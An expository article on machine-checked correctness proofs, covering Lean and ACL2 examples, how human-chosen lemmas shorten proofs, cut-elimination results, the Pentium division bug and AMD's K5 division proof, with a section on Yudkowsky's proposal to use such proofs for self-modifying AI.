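# Machine-checked proofs of program correctness: lemmas, proof length and self-modifying AI

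## What a machine-checked correctness proof is

A machine-checked correctness proof is a mathematical proof that a computer program, or the circuit on a chip, meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what it must do. The steps of the proof are small enough that another program can check every one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces the history of such proofs from Automath, a formal language and proof checker that Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn created in 1967, to Logic for Computable Functions (LCF), which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Later systems include Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, and people have used them on software as large as seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. A proposal dating back to at least 2006 is that an AI able to rewrite its own code could use such proofs to stay reliable as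 it does so.

### One small program

The function below takes two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns the larger. It is written in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them.

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a
```

A programmer can test this function by picking some inputs and checking the results. On 3 and 5 it returns 5, and on 8 and 2 it returns 8. Both answers are right, and the two tests together run both branches of the "if". But if the programmer had mistyped the condition as `a ≤ 5`, the function would still pass both tests. On 4 and 1, it would return 1 instead of 4.

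The same thing happens with real code. *seL4*, the paper on the operating-system kernel, gives a one-line C example that divides x by y if x is less than y, and y by x otherwise. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16 run every line and take every branch, but they miss the division by zero that occurs when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. A human tester would find those inputs in a program this small, but in a big program nobody can be sure of having found every such input. Testing all possible inputs is impractical even for this example. Two 32-bit integers make about 18 billion billion pairs, so a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need nearly six centuries. For the Lean function it is impossible, because natural numbers have no upper limit.

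A proof starts from the specification. For `larger`, the specification requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to a or b. Without the last requirement, a program that returns a + b would meet the specification, and the proof that it did so would be valid. This is why *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods and AI oversight, rates a valid proof of a wrong statement as worse than no proof. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses what was meant, which is much less work than reading the proof.

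The proof itself has two cases.

- If a ≤ b, the function returns b. Then b is at least a by assumption, b is at least b because every number is at least itself, and the result is one of the inputs.
- If a ≤ b is false, the function returns a. Then a is at least a, the result is again one of the inputs, and what remains to show is that b ≤ a.

A formal proof has to justify even that last point, obvious as it seems. It follows from the general fact that for any two natural numbers a and b, a ≤ b or b ≤ a. This fact is a lemma, an intermediate statement that one proves once and then uses in later proofs.

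The lemma has its own proof, by induction on a. When a is 0, the claim holds because 0 ≤ b for every b. Suppose the claim holds for some a. If b ≤ a, then b ≤ a + 1. If a ≤ b, then either a equals b, so b ≤ a + 1, or a is strictly less than b, so a + 1 ≤ b. The claim therefore holds for a + 1 and, by induction, for every number. These few lines cover infinitely many inputs because none of them depends on which numbers a and b are.

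Lean's documentation illustrates the same difference between a test and a theorem, using a function that applies another function twice. One line applies "add 2" twice to 10, which gives 14. A theorem then states that applying "add 2" twice to any natural number a gives a + 4, and Lean proves it by simplifying both sides of the equation symbolically until they are identical.

Lemmas rest on other lemmas, and the chain has to stop somewhere. It stops at the axioms, the statements that a logical system accepts without proof, and at the inference rules, which fix what may follow from what. One such rule allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Lean's logic is a version of dependent type theory, which, according to Lean's tutorial, is strong enough to prove almost any conventional mathematical theorem. (In this logic the induction principle comes with the definition of the natural numbers,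 so users need not add it as a separate axiom.)

A correctness proof is always about a formal model of a program, which is a mathematical object that represents what the program does. For `larger`, the model and the program text are the same because Lean's programming language is part of its logic. For C, someone must first write down in logic what each construct does to the machine's memory, and the proof then holds for C programs as that description defines them. A correctness proof therefore shows that a model of the program or circuit meets its specification, but not that the physical machine behaves like the model. The seL4 proof, for instance, assumes that the compiler and the hardware are correct.

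### From the user's command to the kernel's acceptance

Hardly anyone writes a formal proof out by hand, inference by inference. People use an interactive theorem prover, software in which a person or an AI guides the search for a proof and the computer checks the result. Asterisk's *Automating Math* describes it, for general readers, as a programming language for proofs. Here is the theorem about `larger` as a user might enter it in Lean, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

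```
theorem larger_spec (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split
  · omega
  · omega
```

The lines up to `by` are the specification. After them Lean displays a single goal, which is to prove the three clauses for arbitrary a and b. The remaining lines are commands, which Lean users call tactics. `unfold larger` replaces the function's name with its definition. `split` divides the goal into two at the "if", giving the same two cases as in the proof above. The user may assume that a ≤ b in the first case and that a ≤ b is false in the second. Both goals are now simple arithmetic, and `omega`, a tactic that settles statements about whole numbers involving addition, subtraction, comparison and constants, proves them without being told which lemma to use. In harder proofs no tactic can do that, and the user has to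 state a lemma, prove it and tell the prover to use it.

If the function mistakenly returned b in both branches, the second case would require a proof that a ≤ b under the assumption that a ≤ b is false. No tactic could prove this, so `omega` would fail with an error message and the user would find the bug.

When no goals are left, the search is over, but Lean has not yet accepted the theorem. As the tactics ran, they built a single expression, the proof term, which records the complete argument. For example, one exercise in *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* is to prove that if P implies Q, and Q implies R, then P implies R. In Lean's logic, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Call the two given functions f and g, and let p be a proof of P. Then f(p) is a proof of Q, and g(f(p)) is a proof of R. The expression g(f(p))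 is the main part of the proof term. A program can check the term just by confirming that each function receives an argument of the right kind. The lecture's toy prover does this in two lines of code.

The kernel is the small part of a theorem prover that decides whether to accept a proof. Lean's kernel goes through the finished proof term from the beginning, uses the inference rules to work out which statement it proves, and accepts the theorem if that statement matches the one the user entered. Users can generate the term with tactics or write it directly. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* stresses that the kernel checks a single term either way, and connects this with de Bruijn. HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL instead follow Milner's design, in which the kernel carries out each inference when a tactic invokes it, and no other part of the system can create a theorem.

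Tactics need not be trustworthy. A tactic may contain bugs, rely on guesswork, or pass along a language model's suggestion, but a correct kernel rejects any result that is not a real proof. Users of an interactive theorem prover can therefore let very complicated programs look for proofs while relying on the kernel, a much simpler program, to check them. Kernels have also had bugs, however.

Testing, unlike proof, checks a program only on chosen inputs. Model checking automatically explores every state that a finite model can reach. For `larger` on 8-bit numbers that would mean 65,536 pairs, but the count multiplies with each component that engineers add to a design. Fully automatic solvers, such as `omega`, look for a proof or a counterexample without guidance. They work well for limited kinds of statement but cannot work for all statements. As *seL4* points out, interactive proof can handle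 any property that can be stated in the logic, and infinitely many states. However, it requires creative work from whoever guides it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The proposal to use such proofs for a self-modifying AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), though his draft dates from 31 August 2006. He uses "self-modification" to mean that a program replaces part or all of its own code.

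Yudkowsky was answering people who believed that nobody could build an AI with lasting good intentions, because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its source code and remove any constraint. He first replied that being able to change one's goals is no reason to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently wants people to stay alive. The remaining risk is that an AI that wants to keep its goals could damage them by making a mistake when it rewrites its code.

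Yudkowsky imagines engineers designing a chip with 155 million transistors, which they cannot patch after it leaves the factory. A proof that the design is correct would take billions of steps, and people are too likely to miss an error in a proof that long. The provers of the time could not find the proof alone, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with length. Human mathematicians can find proofs despite this growth, but their informal proofs are sometimes wrong. The engineers therefore have a person choose each lemma, a complex prover generate a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier check the steps. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to both choose lemmas and prove them formally might verify changes to its own code in the same way, and so keep its goals through many rewrites.

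Earlier in the chapter, he addresses the theoretical obstacle that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. The proposal likewise covers an AI whose builders, or whose earlier version, chose its design with a proof in mind, and doesn't offer a way to prove things about arbitrary existing AIs.

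The argument contains three claims, and one could accept any of them while rejecting the others.

Yudkowsky claims that a person who picks the lemmas, or intermediate statements, can lead a prover to a proof that neither would reach alone. He presents this as existing practice, and his wording, read literally, applies it to an entire chip of 155 million interdependent parts. The person's share of the work has shrunk since he wrote. Lean (2026) describes a project to verify part of the smart-contract language Move, in which the language model Claude handled routine cases while people still supplied the new proof strategies. *Provably Safe AI*, a recent talk, proposes leaving more to AI, in a process where a person writes only the specification, an AI writes both the code and the proof, and a small checker decides whether the proof is valid.

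Yudkowsky claims that a formal proof of ten billion steps is "just as reliable as a proof of ten steps". This runs against ordinary experience, in which every further step of a calculation is another chance to make a mistake. He states the claim in a single sentence and gives no separate argument for it.

The claim about self-modification is the most tentative. He introduces it with "perhaps", calls it "one way" an AI might remain knowably stable, and says he will not explore it in detail, referring readers to a 2003 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a related idea. Extending the method from chips to AI would be a large step. Engineers prove a chip design once, before manufacture, against a specification such as "this circuit multiplies", using a prover that is not part of the chip. The AI would need a new proof for every rewrite, its specification would have to express its goals, and the code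 it rewrote could include the prover and verifier on which the next proof relied.

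## How human-chosen lemmas make long proofs feasible

Users of interactive theorem provers routinely divide the work the way Yudkowsky described, and a small exercise about lists shows how.

### Reversing a list twice

A list is a finite sequence such as [1, 2, 3]. In Lean's notation, `[]` is the empty list, and `x :: xs` is the list that begins with the element x and continues with the list xs. Two equations define append (`++`), which joins two lists, and two more define `rev`, which reverses a list:

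```
[]        ++ ys = ys
(x :: xs) ++ ys = x :: (xs ++ ys)

rev []        = []
rev (x :: xs) = rev xs ++ [x]
```

To reverse [1, 2, 3], for example, a program reverses [2, 3] and appends [1] to the result.

The theorem is that reversing a list twice returns the original list, or `rev (rev xs) = xs` for every list xs. The tutorial for Isabelle uses it as an introductory example. Lists can have any length, so the proof goes by induction, starting from `[]` and passing from xs to `x :: xs`. The assumption that the statement holds for xs is the induction hypothesis. For `[]`, both sides compute to `[]`. For `x :: xs`, replacing the inner `rev` by its definition leaves this:

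```
hypothesis:  rev (rev xs) = xs
goal:        rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs
```

The proof attempt gets stuck here because the hypothesis is about `rev (rev xs)`, and the goal doesn't contain that expression, since an append stands between the two reversals. The definitions don't help either, because they apply only to a list that is visibly empty or visibly starts with some element, and `rev xs ++ [x]` is neither while `xs` is unknown.

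A person who looks at the goal can see that it calls for a fact about the reverse of an append. Joining two lists and then reversing gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order:

```
rev_append:  rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs
```

This lemma turns the left side of the goal into `rev [x] ++ rev (rev xs)`. Now `rev [x]` computes to `[x]`, the hypothesis replaces `rev (rev xs)` by `xs`, and `[x] ++ xs` computes to `x :: xs`, which is the right side.

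But `rev_append` needs a proof too. Induction on xs is again the natural choice, and this time both cases stick. When xs is empty, the remaining goal is `rev ys = rev ys ++ []`. It looks too obvious to need a proof, but the definition of append takes apart the list on the left of `++`, and here the empty list is on the right. In the case of `x :: xs`, the hypothesis leads to a goal whose two sides differ only in their brackets:

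```
(rev ys ++ rev xs) ++ [x] = rev ys ++ (rev xs ++ [x])
```

Each goal suggests its own lemma:

```
append_nil:    xs ++ [] = xs
append_assoc:  (xs ++ ys) ++ zs = xs ++ (ys ++ zs)
```

These two need no further lemmas. In the induction step for `append_assoc`, the definition of append moves x to the front on both sides, giving `x :: ((xs ++ ys) ++ zs)` on the left and `x :: (xs ++ (ys ++ zs))` on the right, which are equal by the induction hypothesis. The whole proof consists of four short inductions. The user finds the lemmas by working backward from the main theorem, then submits them to the prover in reverse order so that each is proved before it is used.

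Other lemmas would have worked. For example, one can use the induction hypothesis to replace xs with `rev (rev xs)` on the right of the stuck goal, then replace `rev xs` with ys throughout. This gives `rev (ys ++ [x]) = x :: rev ys`, which induction proves from the definitions alone. *CSCI H343 Data Structures Fall 2025* (2025), a university course, first proves a lemma of this kind for a single appended element, then replaces the element with an arbitrary list to get `rev_append`. The general version needs two extra lemmas here, but it also applies to later theorems in which the second list has more than one element.

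### A theorem that has to be generalised first

The function `rev` is slow, because each append copies the list built so far. Reversing 1,000 elements takes about half a million copying steps. *Theory Itrev*, a later part of the Isabelle tutorial, defines a faster function that collects its result in a second list, the accumulator:

```
itrev []        ys = ys
itrev (x :: xs) ys = itrev xs (x :: ys)
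```

Starting from [1, 2, 3] and an empty accumulator, the function moves one element at a time. The accumulator becomes [1], then [2, 1], then [3, 2, 1], and the function returns it. For 1,000 elements this takes about 1,000 steps. The theorem to prove is that the fast function agrees with the slow one, `itrev xs [] = rev xs`. Induction on xs leads to this:

```
hypothesis:  itrev xs []  = rev xs
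goal:        itrev xs [x] = rev xs ++ [x]
```

The induction hypothesis covers only an empty accumulator, but the accumulator is no longer empty after one step. No lemma about append can fix this, so the user has to change the theorem. Replacing `[]` with `ys` gives `itrev xs ys = rev xs`, which is false because the function also returns the initial contents of `ys`. The correct generalisation is `itrev xs ys = rev xs ++ ys`.

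Even this fails if `ys` stands for one fixed list throughout the induction, because the hypothesis is then about `ys` and the goal is about `x :: ys`. The user has to state the theorem "for all `ys`", so that the hypothesis also covers `x :: ys`. The proof then succeeds using `append_assoc`. Setting `ys` to `[]` and applying `append_nil` gives the theorem that the user originally wanted.

A stronger statement can be easier to prove by induction than a weaker one, because strengthening the statement also strengthens the assumption available in the induction step. The same thing happens with loops, and a compiler can turn `itrev` into a loop. As the loop runs, xs shrinks and ys grows, but `rev xs ++ ys` is [3, 2, 1] at every step. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant, and finding the right generalisation for `itrev` amounts to finding the loop's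 invariant.

*Theory Itrev* suggests two rules of thumb for such cases, replacing constants with variables and putting "for all" before every variable except the induction variable. It warns that neither always works, and that some proofs require a generalisation that comes only from insight into the problem.

### The working cycle in ACL2

In the early 1970s Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began building provers that do induction automatically. The current one, ACL2, has a logic based on the programming language Common Lisp. *Machines Reasoning About Machines* (Moore, 2015) lists the associativity of append among the theorems they proved in the 1970s. Their prover first simplifies a formula with definitions, arithmetic and stored rules. If something remains, it tries moves such as replacing an expression with a variable or discarding an irrelevant hypothesis. If these don't finish the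 proof, it picks an induction and sends the resulting cases back to the simplifier. These moves may find a suitable lemma without help when the goal is as small as the one about `rev`, but on larger goals they often don't, and the prover stops without a proof.

The user then reads the checkpoints that ACL2 prints from the failed attempt, which are the formulas it could not simplify further or was about to try to prove by induction. *The Method*, a page of ACL2's documentation, recommends that users first check whether they believe the formula is a theorem. A false checkpoint may mean that the prover generalised too far, the theorem lacks a hypothesis or the program has a bug, and a lemma would not help in any of these cases.

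If the checkpoint is true, the user looks for simpler facts that together imply it. ACL2's *Generalizing Key Checkpoints* describes these as truths "obvious to you but not to ACL2". The user enters each one as a lemma with the command `defthm`. ACL2 then tries to prove the lemma and, if it succeeds, adds it to a database of rules (Kaufmann, Manolios and Moore, *Computer-Aided Reasoning*, 2000). If the proof fails, it produces new checkpoints, which the user handles in the same way.

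ACL2 usually stores a lemma as a rewrite rule, an equation that the simplifier uses only to replace expressions matching the left side with the right side. ACL2's documentation shows why the direction matters in its introduction to the prover, using the lemma that an element belongs to the reverse of a list exactly when it belongs to the list. Replacing "a belongs to the reverse of b" with "a belongs to b" removes a reversal. The opposite replacement would add a reversal, and because the result would match the rule again, the simplifier would keep adding them until the computer ran out of memory or time.

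After adding a rule, the user restarts the main proof. ACL2's *What questions to ask at key checkpoints* tells users to do this rather than return to the old list of checkpoints, because the new rule may apply much earlier in the proof and prevent those checkpoints from arising. Users repeat this cycle many times in a serious proof. Moore counts 18 lemmas for a proof that the halting problem is undecidable and 1,741 for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

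Isabelle users follow much the same routine, but the automation between the lemmas is different. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes Sledgehammer, a single command that runs external automatic provers on the current goal. These provers can find which library lemmas finish a goal and how to combine them, and Isabelle then constructs and checks its own proof. In the example above, once the user has chosen the induction for `rev_append`, Sledgehammer could find that `append_nil` settles one case and `append_assoc` the other. It would not normally suggest proving `rev_append`, or restate the theorem about `itrev` with a general accumulator.

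### How much search the lemmas save

Suppose a prover has 10 choices at each step and the shortest proof of a theorem has 40 steps. A blind search may have to check 10^40 candidate proofs. At a billion candidates a second, this would take more than 10^23 years.

Suppose that a person divides the same proof into ten lemmas of four steps each, the last of which is the theorem itself. Each lemma has 10^4 candidate proofs. The prover proves each lemma before it begins the next, so the numbers of candidates add instead of multiplying. The total is 10 × 10^4, or 100,000, and at the same speed the search takes a tenth of a millisecond.

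Each stored lemma also gives the prover one more choice at every later step. If the prover has 10 choices per step for the first lemma, 11 for the second and so on up to 19 for the last, the total rises from 100,000 to about 550,000, which is still tiny. But with a library of 10,000 lemmas, even a four-step search would have 10^16 candidates. This is one reason ACL2 lets users disable rules, so that the prover ignores them until they are needed. Real provers also don't search blindly. A simplifier applies whatever rule matches without trying the alternatives, so these figures illustrate how the search grows but don't predict how long a real one takes.

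The calculation leaves out the work of finding the lemmas. If there were a thousand plausible statements for each of the ten places, there would be 10^30 possible lists, and often nobody can tell that a lemma is useful until the main proof succeeds. A person avoids most of this search by understanding what the program does. Someone who knows what reversing a list means doesn't need to try a thousand equations to find `rev_append`. Anyone, human or machine, who has to guess lemmas without such understanding still faces an exponential search.

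### Why lemmas also shorten the proof

So far the proof had 40 steps with or without lemmas, and the lemmas only made it easier to find. Lemmas can also make a proof much shorter.

Let P be some property of numbers, and suppose that P(x) implies P(x + 1) for every x. The aim is to prove that P(x) implies P(x + 2^30). The direct proof applies the assumption 2^30 times, which is more than a billion steps. A shorter proof uses a series of lemmas, one for each k from 1 to 30:

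> Lemma k: for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2^k).

The assumption is the case k = 0. Each later lemma follows from two uses of the one before. Lemma k − 1 leads from x to x + 2^(k−1). Because it holds for every number, it also applies at x + 2^(k−1), and from there it leads to x + 2^(k−1) + 2^(k−1) = x + 2^k. Thirty lemmas with two applications each replace the billion steps with 60, apart from some arithmetic.

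The lemma has to be stated "for every x" because a lemma about one particular number, such as "P(0) implies P(1024)", could not be reused further along the chain.

One can go further by treating k as a variable. Let Q(k) be the statement of Lemma k. Then Q(0) holds, and Q(k) implies Q(k + 1) by the doubling argument, so Q, like P, passes from each number to the next. The same construction applied to Q gives a property R, where R(k) means that Q(x) implies Q(x + 2^k) for every x. R(k) gives Q(2^k), which gives P(2^(2^k)) if P(0) holds. Each new round adds another exponential. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlak (1998) credits this construction to Robert Solovay. If one uses only the case k = 0 of the last property, successive rounds prove P for 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the sixth round proves it for 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. The length of the proof grows only polynomially with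 the number of rounds, if one writes the formulas economically.

### What happens if one removes the lemmas

Logicians have a precise way of asking how much lemmas contribute. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen introduced the sequent calculus, a system of inference rules in which each line of a proof states that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. One of the rules is the cut rule. In its simplest form it reads:

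> If A follows from some assumptions, and C follows from the same assumptions together with A, then C follows from those assumptions alone.

Here A is the lemma. One proves A and uses it to prove C, and A does not appear in the result. If there are no other assumptions, the rule is essentially the step from "A" and "if A then C" to "C".

Gentzen proved that any statement of pure logic that has a proof with cuts also has one without them, and his proof gives a procedure for removing the cuts one by one. Logicians call this cut elimination. Leitsch's *On proof mining by cut-elimination* describes it as eliminating lemmas from proofs. Cut-free proofs suit automation because every formula in them is a part of the theorem, apart from the particular terms that replace its variables. A program searching for such a proof never has to invent an intermediate statement.

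In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that removing the cuts can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of exponentials. Pudlak proves a bound of this kind using the repeated doubling described above. The proofs of his theorems grow polynomially with the number of rounds n when cuts are allowed, but without cuts the number of lines is at least a stack of exponentials whose height grows with n.

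The simpler example shows why. Suppose a proof derives P(m) from P(0) using only individual steps such as "P(7) implies P(8)", and uses fewer than m of them. Then for some i below m, the step from P(i) to P(i + 1) is missing. If P(x) means "x is at most i", then P(0) and every step used in the proof are true, but P(m) is false. The steps therefore can't imply P(m), so any such proof needs at least m of them. A cut-free proof of one of Pudlak's theorems has to work from individual steps like these, and m is the enormous number at the top of the stack.

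The required height of the stack depends on the depth d to which logical symbols are nested in the original proof. Pudlak gives an upper bound on the height that is proportional to d. Buss (2012) showed in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* that the height sometimes has to be d minus a constant, so there is little room for a better general procedure.

The philosopher George Boolos argued for keeping lemmas in *Don't eliminate cut* (1984). He compared two proof methods from logic textbooks: trees, which have no cut rule, and natural deduction, which allows lemmas. He described inferences that have manageable natural deductions but whose smallest trees are too large for anyone to write down.

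### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), Boolos gave a single example with an even larger gap. It uses a function f on the positive integers, which three equations define:

```
f(1, x) = 2x
f(n, 1) = 2
f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
```

The function f grows extremely fast. For example, f(2, x) is 2^x, f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, and f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos. Boolos's premises use only a symbol for "the next number" and don't assume any arithmetic. Two further premises are that a property D holds for 1, and that if D holds for a number, it holds for the next. The conclusion is that D holds for f(5, 5).

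The conclusion clearly follows, because D holds for every positive integer and f(5, 5) is a positive integer. First-order logic can express "for every number" but not "for every set of numbers", so it cannot directly state this argument from the given premises. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) reports Boolos's result that any derivation in a standard first-order system contains at least f(4, 4) symbols. In second-order logic, which can also express "for every set of numbers", the proof takes a page or two.

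The short proof defines N as the smallest set that contains 1 and, for every number in it, the next number. It then uses one induction inside another to show that applying f to numbers in N always gives a number in N. So f(5, 5) is in N, and because D holds for everything in N, it holds for f(5, 5). Ketland formalised the argument as fourteen lemmas, and Isabelle's automatic methods verified each one quickly.

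This is a different kind of saving from the one in Gentzen's theorem. The first-order system that Boolos used already allows intermediate results, but they aren't enough. A stronger language, in which one can define N and state lemmas about it, makes the short proof possible. Kurt Gödel noted in 1936 that moving to a higher-order logic shortens infinitely many proofs "by an extraordinary amount" (quoted in Ketland 2005, *Some more curious inferences*). Isabelle/HOL and Lean both have logics of this more expressive kind.

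In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the short proof automatic provers for higher-order logic could find. None of the provers they tried could solve the problem unaided. The team then added two definitions by hand. One stated what it means for a set to contain the starting element and, with each element, the next. The other stated that f(x, y) belongs to the smallest such set. With these definitions, provers found the lemmas and the rest of the proof, which surprised the team. In a variant where the only help was a statement that a suitable property exists, the prover E found a proof in a few milliseconds. The provers still could not come up with the definitions themselves. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of introducing cuts in a controlled way, because a prover that may use any formula as a lemma has infinitely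 many to choose from.

### How far this applies to proofs about programs

Logicians built the statements in these theorems to force long proofs, so the theorems don't show that a typical program proof would become astronomically long without lemmas. Pudlak says that lower bounds are known only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak proof systems. In the list example, doing without lemmas adds much less length. A prover could show that reversing one particular list of 1,000 elements twice returns the original list by evaluating both reversals, in about a million steps. That is much longer than four inductions, but a computer can do it in moments.

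Some ordinary inferences do become infeasible. For example, if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimated in a 2005 paper that a direct first-order proof of this, with the numbers spelled out in purely logical terms, would probably need more than 100 million symbols. The proof takes only a few lines if it can use the general principle that when there are more objects than places, at least two objects share a place. When Ketland gave an automatic prover a version of this principle for the number seven, it ran for about 21 minutes on his desktop computer. Verification often involves such counting arguments, so the problem isn't confined to towers of exponentials.

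Proofs about programs need lemmas more than Gentzen's theorem suggests. The theorem concerns pure logic, where every provable statement has a proof without lemmas, though it may be very long. Program proofs usually need induction, and with induction it is not always possible to remove every lemma and leave a proof built only from parts of the statement being proved. For example, an attempt to prove `itrev xs [] = rev xs` by induction on xs fails because the induction hypothesis is too weak, and more computation with the same hypothesis would not help.

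These results also don't show how to find lemmas or proofs. They only compare the length of the shortest proof with lemmas to that of the shortest proof without them. Because first-order logic is undecidable, no computable function of a theorem's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. So when a proof attempt has run for an hour, the user can't in general tell from the running time whether the prover needs more time or a better lemma, or whether the statement is false, and has to look at the checkpoints instead.

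## Proofs that chips compute correctly

Chip makers had a new reason to pay for proofs of this kind after 1994, when Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that his Pentium processor gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Intel, which had been selling the Pentium since 1993, had found the fault in its own tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design, but the chips already in people's computers still had the fault. In December Intel agreed to replace them all, at a cost of $475 million.

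### What was wrong with the Pentium

The Pentium divided by a form of long division called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. At each step, the circuit uses the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient in a table. The quotient is in base 4, and its digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If a digit is slightly too large, a negative digit after it can correct the error, but a 0 in place of a 2 is too far off to correct. The Pentium's table had 2,048 cells, and five that should have held 2 held 0.

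In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) puts the Pentium's error rate at one in 9 billion random divisions at double precision, the usual format for scientific work. Most of the errors were tiny, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The rate depended heavily on the data. When the inputs were whole numbers below 100, each reduced by one millionth, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

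A division reaches one of the five cells only after an unlikely run of carries over several steps, so random tests rarely reached them. Tests designed to exercise every part of the table might not have helped either, because, as Pratt points out, engineers who believe that no division can reach a cell won't write a test for it. A correctness proof would have failed at those five cells, because it would have had to show that no division reaches a cell wrongly left blank.

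Intel blamed a script that had left entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s ends. Robert Colwell, architect of the later Pentium Pro, says instead that the engineers had a faulty proof that they could safely shrink the table. The article gives good reasons to doubt this. Colwell says the table came from the older 486 processor, but the 486 had no such table. The Pentium's circuit also had unused rows that the engineers could simply have removed to save space.

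Better evidence for Pratt's warning that hand-checked proofs "build false confidence" comes from work on the divider in AMD's Steamroller processor. Researchers who used ACL2 to check the mathematics behind the divider also showed that a conventional published paper with similar results was fatally flawed.

### AMD's K5 division proof

In the spring of 1995, AMD was developing the K5, its first processor in the Pentium's class. AMD could still fix any bug in the division algorithm because manufacture had not begun, but outside mathematicians could not review the algorithm because it was a trade secret. AMD hired Computational Logic, Inc., where Moore and Matt Kaufmann were developing ACL2, to work with Tom Lynch, the algorithm's designer, on a proof that it was correct. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) describes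 the result.

The K5 divides floating-point numbers with 32 lines of microcode, a program built into the chip. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a limited number of significant bits and a power of two. To divide p by d, the microcode looks up a rough value of 1/d and refines it twice. It multiplies p by this reciprocal to get the first "quotient digit", subtracts that digit times d from p, and repeats these two steps with the remainder. Each digit is a 24-bit floating-point number, and four digits are enough.

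*A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1996) illustrates the method in decimal by dividing 430 by 12. The example uses 0.083 as the approximate reciprocal of 12 and rounds each quotient digit away from zero to two significant figures.

| Remainder | Remainder × 0.083 | Quotient digit |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 35.69 | 36 |
| −2 | −0.166 | −0.17 |
| 0.04 | 0.00332 | 0.0034 |
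| −0.0008 | −0.0000664 | −0.000067 |

The four digits add up to 35.833333. The first was too large, and the second corrected it by being negative.

The specification comes from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. It requires the result that one would get by dividing with infinite precision and then rounding. The theorem is therefore short:

```
divide(p, d, mode) = round(p / d, mode)
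```

Here p and d are any floating-point numbers with 64 significant bits and a 15-bit exponent, d is not 0, and `mode` sets the precision and direction of rounding. Moore estimates that testing every case on Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of 2015, would take about 8 × 10^24 years.

In the ACL2 model, a line of microcode normally computes an exact mathematical value and then rounds it to the number of bits available. Some lines are instead marked as needing no rounding, and the model returns an error if the exact value doesn't fit. The team split the proof into two parts. One shows that the final result is correctly rounded if every intermediate value fits in its register, and the other proves that they all fit.

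The most important lemmas bound the errors. One of them shows that the refined reciprocal is never more than 1/d in magnitude and has a relative error below 2^−28. Its proof starts with the lookup table. ACL2 confirmed by direct calculation that each of the 128 entries is accurate to within 3/512 at both ends of the range of divisors it serves. This took about a hundredth of a second, and no entry could escape the check because someone thought it didn't matter. Each refinement then replaces the current approximation s with s(2 − sd). If s = (1/d)(1 + e), where e is the relative error, the new value is

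```
(1/d)(1 + e)(1 − e) = (1/d)(1 − e²)
```

so each refinement squares the error. It falls from below 0.006 to about 0.00003, and then to about 1.2 billionths. Rounding adds a little more, but the total stays below 2^−28, which is about 3.7 billionths.

The Digit Separation lemma uses this bound to show that the binary exponent of each nonzero quotient digit is at least 23 lower than that of the digit before, so neighbouring 24-bit digits overlap by at most one bit. To prove it, Moore and colleagues rewrote the quantity they wanted to bound as the sum of two terms. Because the terms have opposite signs and each is within the bound, their sum is too. They call this rewriting perhaps the most surprising move of the proof, and nothing would direct an automatic simplifier to a step of this kind.

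The remaining danger was in adding up the digits, because rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. For example, rounding 0.46 to one decimal place gives 0.5, which then rounds to 1, but rounding 0.46 directly to a whole number gives 0. The microcode avoids this with "sticky" rounding, which drops the extra bits but sets the last remaining bit to 1 if any dropped bit was 1, to record that something was lost. The team found one lemma, Sticky Plus, unusually hard to prove. It gives conditions under which sticky-rounding the smaller of two numbers before adding them doesn't change the sticky-rounded sum.

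The exact quotient, p/d, is the sum of the first three digits and a small leftover, which the fourth digit approximates. The leftover is so small that it affects the final rounding only through its sign and whether it is zero, and the fourth digit matches it in both. It follows from these lemmas that the sum of the four digits rounds to the same number as p/d.

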